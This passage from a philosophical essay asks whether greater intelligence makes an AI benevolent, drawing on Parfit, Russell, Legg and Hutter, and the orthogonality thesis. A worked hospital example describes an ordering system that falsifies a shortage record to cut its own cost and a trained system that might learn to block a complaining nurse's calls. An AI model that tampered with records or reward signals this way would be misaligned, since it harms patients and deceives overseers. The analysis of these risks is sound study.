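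If Parfit is right, some aims can be criticised as irrational, and a very intelligent agent in the thick sense would not have them. But the example concerns a man's own pain. Parfit also imagined a man who cares deeply about people living within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. He thought this was irrational too, since a stranger's suffering matters no less just beyond that distance. He wrote, however, that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational".

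That remark is a problem for anyone who hopes to get benevolence from the thick sense. Unlike the man with the one-mile limit, a machine that cares about nobody draws no arbitrary line between people, because it treats them all alike. To find fault with the machine, one must hold that reason requires everyone to care about the needs of others. Parfit presented this as a claim that a critic of desires might make, and deliberately left open whether to accept it. So benevolence follows only from a stronger version of the thick sense that requires concern for others, not from a weaker version that only rules out arbitrary aims.

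### Better at making decisions

Russell's remark that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions" rests on the difference between the two senses. He made almost the same point in November 2014 in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), where he said the danger of AI comes from its ability to make high-quality decisions. Quality here means the expected utility of the outcome, and a human designer has presumably supplied the utility function. If that function leaves out something people care about, a system that maximises it may push that thing to an extreme, as in the example of the empty fridge at the hospital.

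The remark seems to come from Russell's early 2015 essay "Will They Make Us Better People?", a response to that year's Edge question, "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?". Russell notes that AI researchers tend to excuse a machine whose utility function is wrong, on the grounds that its decisions were excellent and someone else was responsible for the function. He questions this excuse, since we would blame a person who behaved the same way. We expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

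Russell's proposal differs slightly from the thick sense, though it sounds similar. He wants machines to learn what people value, for example by watching what they do. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in that house, without coming to want any itself. The standard for its decisions is then the aims of the people it serves, which need not be its own or ones that everyone has reason to share. If those people are cruel, a machine that meets this standard perfectly will serve their cruel aims well. Russell hopes to draw on the broad system of human values rather than one owner's, which reduces the problem, but he acknowledges that human values vary and that people often fail to live up to them.

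### Wisdom as a part of intelligence

Other writers want intelligence, or at least what we look for in it, to include choosing worthwhile goals. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of human-level AI depends on somebody's view of which goals are worthwhile. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which makes other work count for less. Another proposal would test whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months, and a third would test whether it can make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Each rewards something different, and choosing between them is partly political.

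Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. This differs from the thick sense of "right". Their argument is convincing, but it concerns only the values of the people who define intelligence. A machine could pass the money test without valuing money. Even if a committee chose tests that reflected kinder values, a machine could pass them without being kind.

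The AI researcher Mark Waser accepts that intelligence alone allows any goal, but argues that wisdom brings benevolence. He defines wisdom as choosing the goal of fulfilling as many goals as possible. Wisdom in this sense very nearly brings benevolence if other people's goals count for their own sake, but only because the definition already includes concern for others. This leaves open why a machine with some other goal should give it up for this one.

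A more sweeping thesis, called "superwisdom", appeared in 2025. On this view, telling better from worse is part of intelligence, so a machine that could keep improving itself would come to recognise and preserve objective value, including humanity. Much of the evidence for it comes from geometry and biology. For instance, hexagonal cells divide a surface into equal areas with the least total length of wall, and any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover this.

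Critics objected that recognising a pattern is different from valuing it for its own sake. The hexagon is the best shape for someone who wants to save wax, but a mind that doesn't care about wax can know the theorem without acting on it. Critics also suspected that the thesis appealed to people partly because they thought cooperation benefits those who cooperate. That is true among humans, who have roughly similar powers, but a machine that could copy itself and build robots to do its work would have less to gain from cooperating with us. Both objections seem right, so the thesis shows at most that intelligent minds would agree about what is efficient for a given purpose.

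In an answer that MIRI excerpts, Alexander Wissner-Gross gives a simpler argument for a similar conclusion. He suggests that intelligent machines will try to keep their future options open, and that hostile acts would be highly unintelligent because they are hard to undo. This is an argument in the thin sense, since it recommends friendliness as good policy for the machine. Like the courier who drives medicine to the clinic for a bonus, such a machine would have no reason to stay friendly once friendliness stopped benefiting it. For safety, Wissner-Gross suggests that we consider designing machines to maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own.

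### Following past examples

*ACI 9 What is Intelligence* proposes that a system should follow precedents, which might seem to define "right" without any theory of reasons. In the hospital, the system might study several years of orders placed by a respected pharmacist. This has the practical advantage that she never needs to express her judgment as a number.

But somebody has to choose the examples. If they come from the administrator who cared only about expired vials, the system will learn to leave the fridge empty. We could choose examples that served the system's own aims, which takes us back to the thin sense, or examples that really were right, which requires a standard for identifying them. New cases are also a problem, as they were for the porter's list. The pharmacist's old orders fit both "keep ten vials" and "keep enough for the time it takes to get more", but these rules give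 different answers if deliveries become faster. To prefer the second rule, the system needs some account of what the orders were for. Precedents are useful evidence of what is right, but they don't settle what makes it right.

### Why the definition alone cannot establish benevolence

Someone who argues that a very intelligent machine would be benevolent, because intelligence means deciding rightly, now faces a dilemma:

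1. "Right" is meant in either the thin sense or the thick sense.
2. In the thin sense, an agent can decide rightly in pursuit of any aims it happens to have, so its intelligence tells us nothing about whether it is benevolent.
3. In the thick sense, benevolence may follow by definition, if reason requires every agent to care about others and an intelligent agent has the aims that reason requires.
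4. But then a machine that outperforms everyone at science and strategy need not count as intelligent, because it may lack those aims.
5. So in neither sense can we infer from a machine's superiority at science and strategy that it is benevolent.

Parfit noticed a similar trick in theories of rationality. Some philosophers hold that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. If someone wants something mad, such a philosopher may say that this person can't be thinking clearly. Parfit replied that if this is true by definition, it is trivial, because the philosopher has to decide which desires are mad before deciding who is thinking clearly.

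The hospital would face the same difficulty if it tried to buy a system certified as intelligent in the thick sense. The certifier could check the system's forecasts against admissions, but would need another test of whether the system cared about patients for their own sake.

Premise 1 might seem too neat, since there are positions between the agent's own aims and reasons that hold for everyone. One is that a decision is right if it serves the aims the agent would have after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them over. But whether every agent would then care about others is a factual question about how agents change their minds, and Parfit thought the answer was hard to predict even for humans. Another position is the weaker thick sense, which rules out only arbitrary aims, and a machine that cares about nobody can satisfy it.

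The best defence of the thick sense is to accept all five steps but argue that the two abilities occur together in practice. A doctor may reasonably define a disease by two symptoms if they share a cause, and finding one symptom is then good evidence of the other. Good scientists are skilled at noticing when a difference is irrelevant, and the man with the one-mile limit seems to lack that skill. Perhaps a mind with an extraordinary amount of it would also see that its own aims are not special, and would start to take other people's into account. This is a serious possibility, but it is a claim about how minds work, so it needs evidence that no definition of intelligence can supply.

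## Intelligence as optimising a goal built into a system

### The ability to achieve goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", without specifying which goals. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a 2020 paper by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, examines this phrase. The word "computational" excludes strength and money, so a crane's lifting power doesn't count towards intelligence, but working out which crate to lift first does.

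Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* quotes similar views from other founders of the field. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon looked for behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system", and Marvin Minsky took intelligence to be the ability to solve hard problems. Sutton and three colleagues later suggested that maximising total reward might be enough to explain intelligence and the abilities that go with it, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). None of these accounts requires the ends to be good.

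McCarthy admitted in 2007 that researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) replies, sensibly, that people can define intelligence without knowing how it works. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the word "engine" is likewise defined by what engines do. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion.

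### Optimisation power

McCarthy's wording doesn't include a way to measure the ability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure for agents whose preferences are known. It ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share, p, that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. The agent's optimisation power is log₂(1/p) bits. An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each additional bit means that p is half as large.

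Over ten mornings, the hospital in snake country can choose among 1,024 patterns of ordering or not ordering antivenom. A system that finds the best pattern scores 10 bits, and one that finds any of the best four scores at least 8. Over twenty mornings there are about a million patterns, so finding the best one scores 20 bits.

These scores assume that every pattern was equally likely initially. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the assumption explicit by including a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or did some standard thing. If an experienced porter would have found the best pattern half the time, the system that replaces him scores only 1 bit for finding it.

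A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts an agent makes. A program that tests all 1,024 patterns in simulation gets the same score as one that goes almost straight to the best. A porter who tosses a coin each morning will also occasionally score 10 bits by chance. Yudkowsky doesn't equate bits with intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimisation across many domains, so the porter's lucky scores would not make him intelligent under that definition.

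The patterns can be ranked by any criterion. A poisoner who ranked them by how many patients they killed would also score 10 bits for finding the deadliest.

### Prediction and steering

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards some result. The stock market predicts in one narrow field, and the chess program Stockfish steers in another.

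Predictions can be judged against what happens, but some scoring rules reward exaggeration. For example, a forecaster might think there is an 80% chance that no snakebite patient will come today. If her score is the probability she gave to what actually happened, claiming 100% scores 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% scores 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out her score on days when a patient does come.) Scoring her by the logarithm of that probability removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who claims 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Under that rule, honest forecasts score best on average, and forecasters with the same information tend to agree more as they improve.

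Steering has no such standard, because it depends on where the agent is trying to go. In the supplement's example, Alice loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Bob has steered well and Alice has steered badly. Likewise, two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides.

The supplement concludes that a system's predictions become more accurate as it grows more capable, but its goal doesn't automatically move closer to what people think is good. The argument relies partly on the claim that no goal is objectively correct, which Parfit and other defenders of the thick sense of "right" would dispute. The practical point holds without that claim, because even if some goals really are better than others, an engineer can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window but has no equally simple way to check a system's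 goal.

Building a machine that only predicts would not avoid the difficulty either. Good prediction often requires experiments, and an experimenter who discovers halfway through that she needs stronger magnets has to change her plans. According to the supplement, a very good predictor will therefore probably do some steering as well.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

A general measure of intelligence has to cover many tasks, some of which nobody has thought of yet. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a plain statement, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

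Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that it meets a condition on rewards described below.

The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action. The formula does not depend on how the agent works internally, so Ned Block's machine full of stored conversations would count as intelligent if it did well enough. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that they "simply do not care" whether the agent is clever or absurdly inefficient.

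An environment, μ, takes the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player would notice after a while and change the guess.

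V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Researchers often give less weight to later rewards instead, but this limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead.

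The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter apply the principle to a single decision in a game. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". For twelve rounds, "Yes" has won the note. If the player says "Yes" in the thirteenth round, the man will shoot him. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer, because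 the player had no way of knowing this. So they judge an action by its expected outcome, as Russell does, and their measure has more in common with the right-decision definition than its wording about achieving goals suggests.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every possible future in every environment consistent with its experience. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general.

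### How the ranking can reverse

An example with only two environments shows how the formula works. The first has complexity 2, so its weight is 1/4, and the second has complexity 4, so its weight is 1/16. Agent A's expected reward is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, for a total of 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.2125. Agent B's expected rewards are 0.5 and 1.0, for a total of 0.1875. Agent A is therefore more intelligent by this measure.

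Now suppose that a different reference machine swaps the two complexities.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with complexities 2 and 4 | Score with complexities 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2125 | 0.1000 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1875 | 0.2813 |

Agent B now wins easily, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters little. Any such computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. They say this addition is small for reasonable machines. It is small relative to the description of an environment that takes millions of bits, but the simplest environments carry the most weight, and there a change of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking. An agent that learned quickly in almost every environment would probably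 score well on any reasonable machine, so the choice mainly affects closer comparisons like the one between A and B.

### Who sets the rewards

In the formula, the agent receives its rewards from the environment and never judges them. One environment might reward the agent for keeping patients alive, and another, only slightly more complex, might reward it for letting them die. An agent with a very high score has to do well in nearly all the simpler environments, whatever they reward, so an agent that refused to let patients die in the second environment would lose points.

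Legg and Hutter do not let the agent control its own rewards because, they write, it could then give itself the maximum reward forever, and the measure would become meaningless. They compare this with a person taking drugs. They add that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that inspects the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. That model works only as long as the agent cannot tamper with the goal system.

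### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for its tasks. He means that the system has limited memory and speed, and that new tasks on any subject can arrive at any time, with deadlines.

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability. A program that sorts a list the same way every time has no intelligence, however useful it is, and neither does the hospital's ordering system if its rules never change. Wang also treats adaptation as an attempt, which need not succeed to be intelligent. If a system adjusts sensibly to past experience and the world then changes, the adjustment was still intelligent. However, another of his definitions, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, does include success: the ability of a system "to achieve its goals" under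 the same shortages.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) test this view with the Fragile Genius, a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably feed or clothe himself. He copes badly when knowledge and resources run short, yet most people would call him intelligent. They add that most of us are like him, since we depend on an elaborate society to keep us going. They suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, which seems right, because a definition that excluded the composer would not match what people mean by intelligence.

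Wang also disagrees with Legg and Hutter's view that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that people don't usually admire someone for trying every possibility and picking the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. Wang has the stronger case for anyone building a real machine, which won't have time to try every possibility. Legg and Hutter can still say that two machines that perform equally well are equally useful, even if one uses more resources.

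### Objective, heuristics and sensors

In a built system, the objective, the heuristics and the sensors can each fail while the other two work. When all three work, the hospital's ordering system buys antivenom only on mornings when the forecast is "high", and its average cost is 120 a day, including the harm to patients who go without antivenom.

A sensor can fail, for example when the thermometer behind the forecast ends up in direct sunlight and makes every day look dangerous. The system then orders every morning, and the cost rises to 200. If the fault makes every day look safe, the system never orders and the cost is 500. In both cases the system reasons correctly from faulty data.

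The heuristics fail if the system has an accurate forecast and the right objective but uses a poor rule, such as ordering antivenom only on the morning after a bite. If bites on different days are independent, it orders on one day in ten, which costs an average of 20 a day. On the other nine days in ten, it has no antivenom and a one in ten chance of needing it, which adds 450 to the average daily cost, for a total of 470.

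By the goal-optimising definition, a system with bad heuristics is less intelligent. A broken sensor makes a system less capable, but it seems unfair to call the system less intelligent for having worse information, so comparisons of intelligence should give both systems the same information. A bad objective makes a system neither less intelligent nor less capable.

The system may detect the first two faults itself. If the forecast is repeatedly "high" but few patients come, the admissions records will show that the thermometer is faulty. If the ordering rule leads to frequent shortages, they will show up in the costs. But the system judges these results by its objective and has no other standard for checking that objective, so a person has to check it.

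### A fine of 1,000 for a harm of 5,000

Suppose the regulator fines the hospital 1,000 for every recorded shortage, and an administrator enters the fine in the system's objective instead of the full loss of 5,000. The real cost below counts the 5,000 and not the fine, because the fine only moves money from the hospital to the regulator. An order still costs 200, and everything else stays the same.

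Without a forecast, the chance of need is 0.1 each day. Under the system's objective, the expected cost of not ordering is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is less than the 200 cost of ordering, so the system never orders. The actual expected cost of never ordering is 500 a day.

With the forecast, the system still doesn't order on a "low" day, when the expected fine is 20. On a "high" day the expected fine is 420, so it orders. The average cost under its own objective is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 56. The real cost is 120, the same as with the correct objective.

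Then the hospital gives the system access to the shortage record. For 10 a day, the system can enter a false report each morning that there is antivenom in the fridge. It has to enter the report before anyone knows whether a patient will come, but the regulator then never sees a shortage. Because this costs less than any alternative, even on a "low" day, the system falsifies the record every morning and never orders, which keeps its own cost at 10 while the real cost is 510.

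| What the system has | What it does | Daily cost by its objective | Real daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Never orders | 100 | 500 |
| The forecast | Orders on "high" days | 56 | 120 |
| The forecast and access to the record | Never orders, and falsifies the record | 10 | 510 |

The system improves at every step as measured by its own objective. The first gain in capability helps patients by cutting the expected loss from shortages from 500 a day to 80. The second raises that loss back to 500, so patients are no better off than without a forecast. The remaining 10 of the real cost is what the hospital pays for the false reports.

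The middle row should worry an inspector most, because in it the faulty system makes exactly the same decisions as one with the correct objective. A system that counts the full 5,000 places an order whenever the chance of need is above 0.04, while one that counts the fine does so whenever the chance is above 0.2. The forecast chance is always either 0.02 or 0.42, never between those two thresholds, so an inspector could watch the decisions for years and find nothing wrong.

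Better information can also do harm even when the system doesn't cheat. If the chance of need is 0.25 at the height of the snake season, for example, the expected fine without a forecast is 250, so the system orders every day and the real cost is 200. Suppose a forecast then puts the chance at 0.15 on half the days and 0.35 on the other half. On the quieter days the expected fine drops to 150, and the system stops ordering. Its own average cost falls from 200 to 175, but the average real cost rises from 200 to 475, because patients bear an expected loss of 750 on each quieter day.

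Correcting the number from 1,000 to 5,000 would fix the problem in snake season but might not stop the cheating. If the objective counts only recorded shortages, the system can still avoid the whole charge for 10 a day. The objective would have to count the shortages themselves, but in practice the system detects those through records and sensors. Legg and Hutter's worry about an agent that controls its own rewards applies even to this ordinary hospital software.

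### Designed goals and acquired goals

The hospital's system pursued the objective that somebody wrote into it. Engineers instead train many modern AI systems. They choose an objective, let the system act, and adjust its internal numbers so that it scores better next time. After many rounds the system has a large collection of learned heuristics, and nobody has directly written a goal into any of them. The designed goal is what the training score measures, and the acquired goal is whatever the trained system actually pursues.

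Animal trainers face the same difficulty. Legg and Hutter note that a trainer cannot explain the goal to an animal and has to reward it instead, so learning what the task is gets mixed up with learning how to do it. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting on command may have learned to sit whenever a hand moves towards a pocket, and nobody will notice if the trainer always reaches for the biscuit while giving the command.

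The hospital could train a new system on three years of records, with a score that counts the full 5,000 for a real shortage. During those years, a ward sister may have phoned the pharmacy to complain each time the antivenom ran out. The system might learn to prevent the shortages or to prevent the phone calls. Both goals lead to the same orders, so they get the same training score. The two goals would lead to different actions only once the system could affect the calls in some other way, for instance if the hospital later let it manage the switchboard and it could block the sister's number.

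A well-chosen objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will acquire the goal its designers had in mind, and a system trained on a badly chosen one may still acquire a good goal. If a system had been trained on the fine of 1,000, in years when the forecast was always 0.02 or 0.42, nothing in its training would have distinguished the fine from the full harm, and it might have ended up with heuristics that suit patients well.

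An AI's makers choose its objective, but they may not know what goals the system has acquired from it. This complicates a remark by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that an AI's makers impose its goals on it. According to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, more data and computing power may automatically correct a particular mistake in prediction, but there is no simple score, safe from gaming, for how far a system is trying to bring about the outcome its makers want.

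### When a system has a goal

Saying that a machine acquires goals assumes that it can have them. Sutton raised this problem for McCarthy's definition by asking whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises Sutton's answer, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, having a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards a thing, and a goal-seeking system is one that people can understand more usefully by its outcomes than by its mechanism. Someone living in the house understands the thermostat best as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its switch and wiring.

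Yudkowsky gives "usefully" a more exact meaning. Describing something as having a goal is useful if the description saves more words than it takes to state, so that an observer who knows the thing's goal and how powerful it is can describe its future behaviour more briefly. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads". Goals become useful when an observer can disturb a system and cannot predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict where it will end up. For example, someone playing the chess program Stockfish can rarely guess its next ten moves, but can be fairly sure that it will win.

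A result that looks optimised is not always evidence that an agent optimised it. A commenter on his post points out that if any agent who might be involved would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no such agent was at work, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. In the same way, a clumsy forgery found in a master forger's house suggests that somebody else made it.

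The stance is flawed because it makes a system's goals depend on who is observing the system. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people from the workings of their brains without mentioning their goals. Those people would still want things. Likewise, an engineer's ability to explain the ordering system as arithmetic does not help a patient who has no antivenom.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, seeks a way to identify goals that depends less on the observer. It proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. The paper applies this approach to systems ranging from simple physical ones to living organisms and language models.

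This kind of intervention is easy to try on a thermostat. Turning the dial from 20 to 17 changes the temperature at which the room settles, so the dial stores the target. A marble in a bowl also returns to the same place after a push, but nothing in it corresponds to a dial. When a warm lamp is held next to the thermostat, the heating goes off while the room is still cold, because the thermostat controls the reading on its sensor. Controlling that reading normally controls the room's temperature too. A thermostat cannot hold up the lamp itself, but the hospital's system did something very similar when it falsified the record.

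In the ordering system, an engineer could find the number 1,000, change it and see whether the orders change. In a large trained system, no line of code contains the goal, which may be spread over millions of learned numbers if it is there at all. The 2026 paper ends with a research programme for measuring, locating and controlling goals in such systems. That work would matter a good deal for benevolence, because engineers could identify a system's goal without having to guess it from good behaviour.

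### Whether "more intelligent" is a single scale

Anyone who asks whether a more intelligent machine would be kinder assumes that machines can be more or less intelligent overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this assumption is mostly wrong. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting point, but they reject combining performance across different goals and environments into one number. There are vastly many goals and environments, and any way of weighing them against each other is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different number.

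Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would share. An image classifier that correctly labels thousands of photographs may label a strawberry a toy poodle. They cite experiments suggesting that classifiers fooled in this way are responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, though people often treat such mistakes as proof that the machine understands nothing. They add that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. They also warn enthusiasts that a high IQ test score, which may go with other abilities in people, is weak evidence of what else a machine can do.

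The toy case supports them, because agents A and B swapped ranks when the weights changed, and Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one of many possible choices of weights. Legg and Hutter themselves doubt that humans would score especially high on their measure, because so much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

One system is still more intelligent than another on any reasonable weighting if it does at least as well at every goal in every environment, and better at some. Even when neither system meets that condition, a single scale can be a fair summary if abilities tend to rise together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". How weak these correlations are in AI systems is an empirical question, and the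 answer may change as the systems change.

If abilities can improve separately, a machine might become much better at chemistry without improving at noticing that a patient is frightened, so it matters which abilities are growing. A faulty objective can also make a machine harmful before it surpasses people generally, as with the hospital's system, which needed only a little arithmetic and permission to edit one record.

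## Whether skill at reaching goals settles which goals are pursued

The goal-optimising definition puts no condition on a system's goals. Highly capable systems might still all end up with similar goals, perhaps kind ones, but according to the orthogonality thesis they don't have to.

### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every field, could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

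People find it hard to believe that skill at reaching goals doesn't settle which goals are pursued, which Bostrom attributes to the narrow range of minds they have met. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were almost identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its young because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

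The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to how a system makes decisions to count as that system's goal. And a highly intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent, and could alter itself, would soon lose its intelligence.

The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, do motivate people by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Its mind might even be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

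Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, because the man could be a superb planner either way.

### Armstrong's arguments

Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis at greater length in *General purpose intelligence*, but he begins by admitting that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that concern the agent's own intelligence, and goals that are too complicated to use, since an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will never get much done. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

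His first argument uses AIXI, the ideal agent that nobody can build. He imagines giving AIXI a goal and having it design the best real-world machine for achieving that goal. The result would be a highly intelligent agent that obeys the laws of physics. AIXI doesn't need to exist for the argument to hold, because whether a design works doesn't depend on who made it.

Someone who rejects the thesis could reply that AIXI would fail at the task. Armstrong answers with a thought experiment in which a powerful and truthful being orders humanity to design an efficient machine with a certain goal, promises never to switch it on, and threatens to destroy everyone if they fail. People have a million years and all the resources they want. Whoever rejects the thesis has to say that people would still fail for some goals, and it is hard to see what would stop them from succeeding.

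Armstrong then turns to machines that people might build, starting with those at the human level. Some designs store the goal separately, as the hospital's ordering system does, so an engineer can change it. Trained systems usually don't, so for them he relies on the enormous range of human motives. He assumes that if any human has ever had a goal, people who can build AI at all could build one with the same goal.

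He extends the range further with the example of a hostage. A person with a gun to their head will work hard and cleverly at almost any task, though their intelligence hasn't changed. A programmer could build the gunman and the hostage into one machine, where a simple part measures progress towards the goal and punishes a clever part for failure.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superhuman machines. People would have to create them through some long process, perhaps of repeated self-improvement, and every such process might lead to the same few goals. He calls this idea convergence and finds it very unlikely. The builders would try to keep the machine from drifting away from their own goals, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts, even if they anticipated it. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer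 would have to be before it "started feeding the hungry". The joke is a little unfair, since a chess computer has no information about the hungry, while a superintelligence would have plenty.

His best argument concerns oracles, which are superintelligent systems that only answer questions about the world. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to and then choose the best one, so the pair would behave like a superintelligence with that goal. Any superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if this skill disappeared whenever somebody wanted to use it for a different purpose. The argument assumes that the oracle has no preferences about how people use its answers. An oracle that cared about patients might mislead a poisoner,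 as someone who believes in convergence will expect.

### Possible, buildable and likely

Even if a highly intelligent agent with a dreadful goal is possible, people might not be able to build one, and even if they could, such an agent might still be unlikely. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible, and he notes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very difficult in practice. Armstrong argues that such agents are possible and, less confidently, that people could build them.

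| Argument | Supports "possible" | Supports "buildable" | Supports "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI could design a machine for any goal | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers can change a goal stored in one place | Yes | Yes, for machines designed that way | No |
| Humans have had a vast range of motives | Yes | Yes, at the human level | Weakly |
| An oracle could advise an AI with any goal | Yes | Yes, if people can build an oracle | No |
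| Builders would resist any drift from their own goals | Yes | Yes | Only that the builders' goals would survive |

The entry "weakly" reflects the list of scientists that opens Armstrong's paper. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski became a murderer. Armstrong takes these examples as a hint that high intelligence has little effect on ethics. But they are a few anecdotes about one species, and he chose them to show variety.

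The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could be hostile or indifferent to humans, but it tells us very little about how likely that is. Similarly, a locksmith has all the skills of a good burglar and could use them to steal, but that doesn't tell us how many locksmiths do. People often cite the thesis as if it showed that a superintelligence would probably be hostile or indifferent. Its name encourages this reading, because "orthogonal" suggests to many readers that two things are uncorrelated.

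Developers don't pick a machine's goals at random. Nearly all of them want a machine that people can live with, and they train it accordingly. This weakens the popular argument that fatal goals are likely, and not just possible, because only a tiny part of the vast range of possible goals is compatible with human life. On that argument, a goal picked at random would almost certainly be fatal. Building a capable mind might also involve giving it some human motives. If the easiest method were to copy a human brain in software, for instance, the copy might inherit that person's concerns, though Bostrom warns that the copying could corrupt them.

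There are also reasons for pessimism. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. Training can also give a system a goal its designers did not intend, as with the ordering system that might have learned to prevent the ward sister's phone calls. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives what he calls tentative reasons to think the thesis would hold for a superintelligence made by methods close to today's machine learning.

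These considerations are all about how people build machines, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on how they turn out. Armstrong says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. This modest conclusion is enough to refute the argument that a machine must be kind because it is intelligent.

### Why an agent would usually keep its goal

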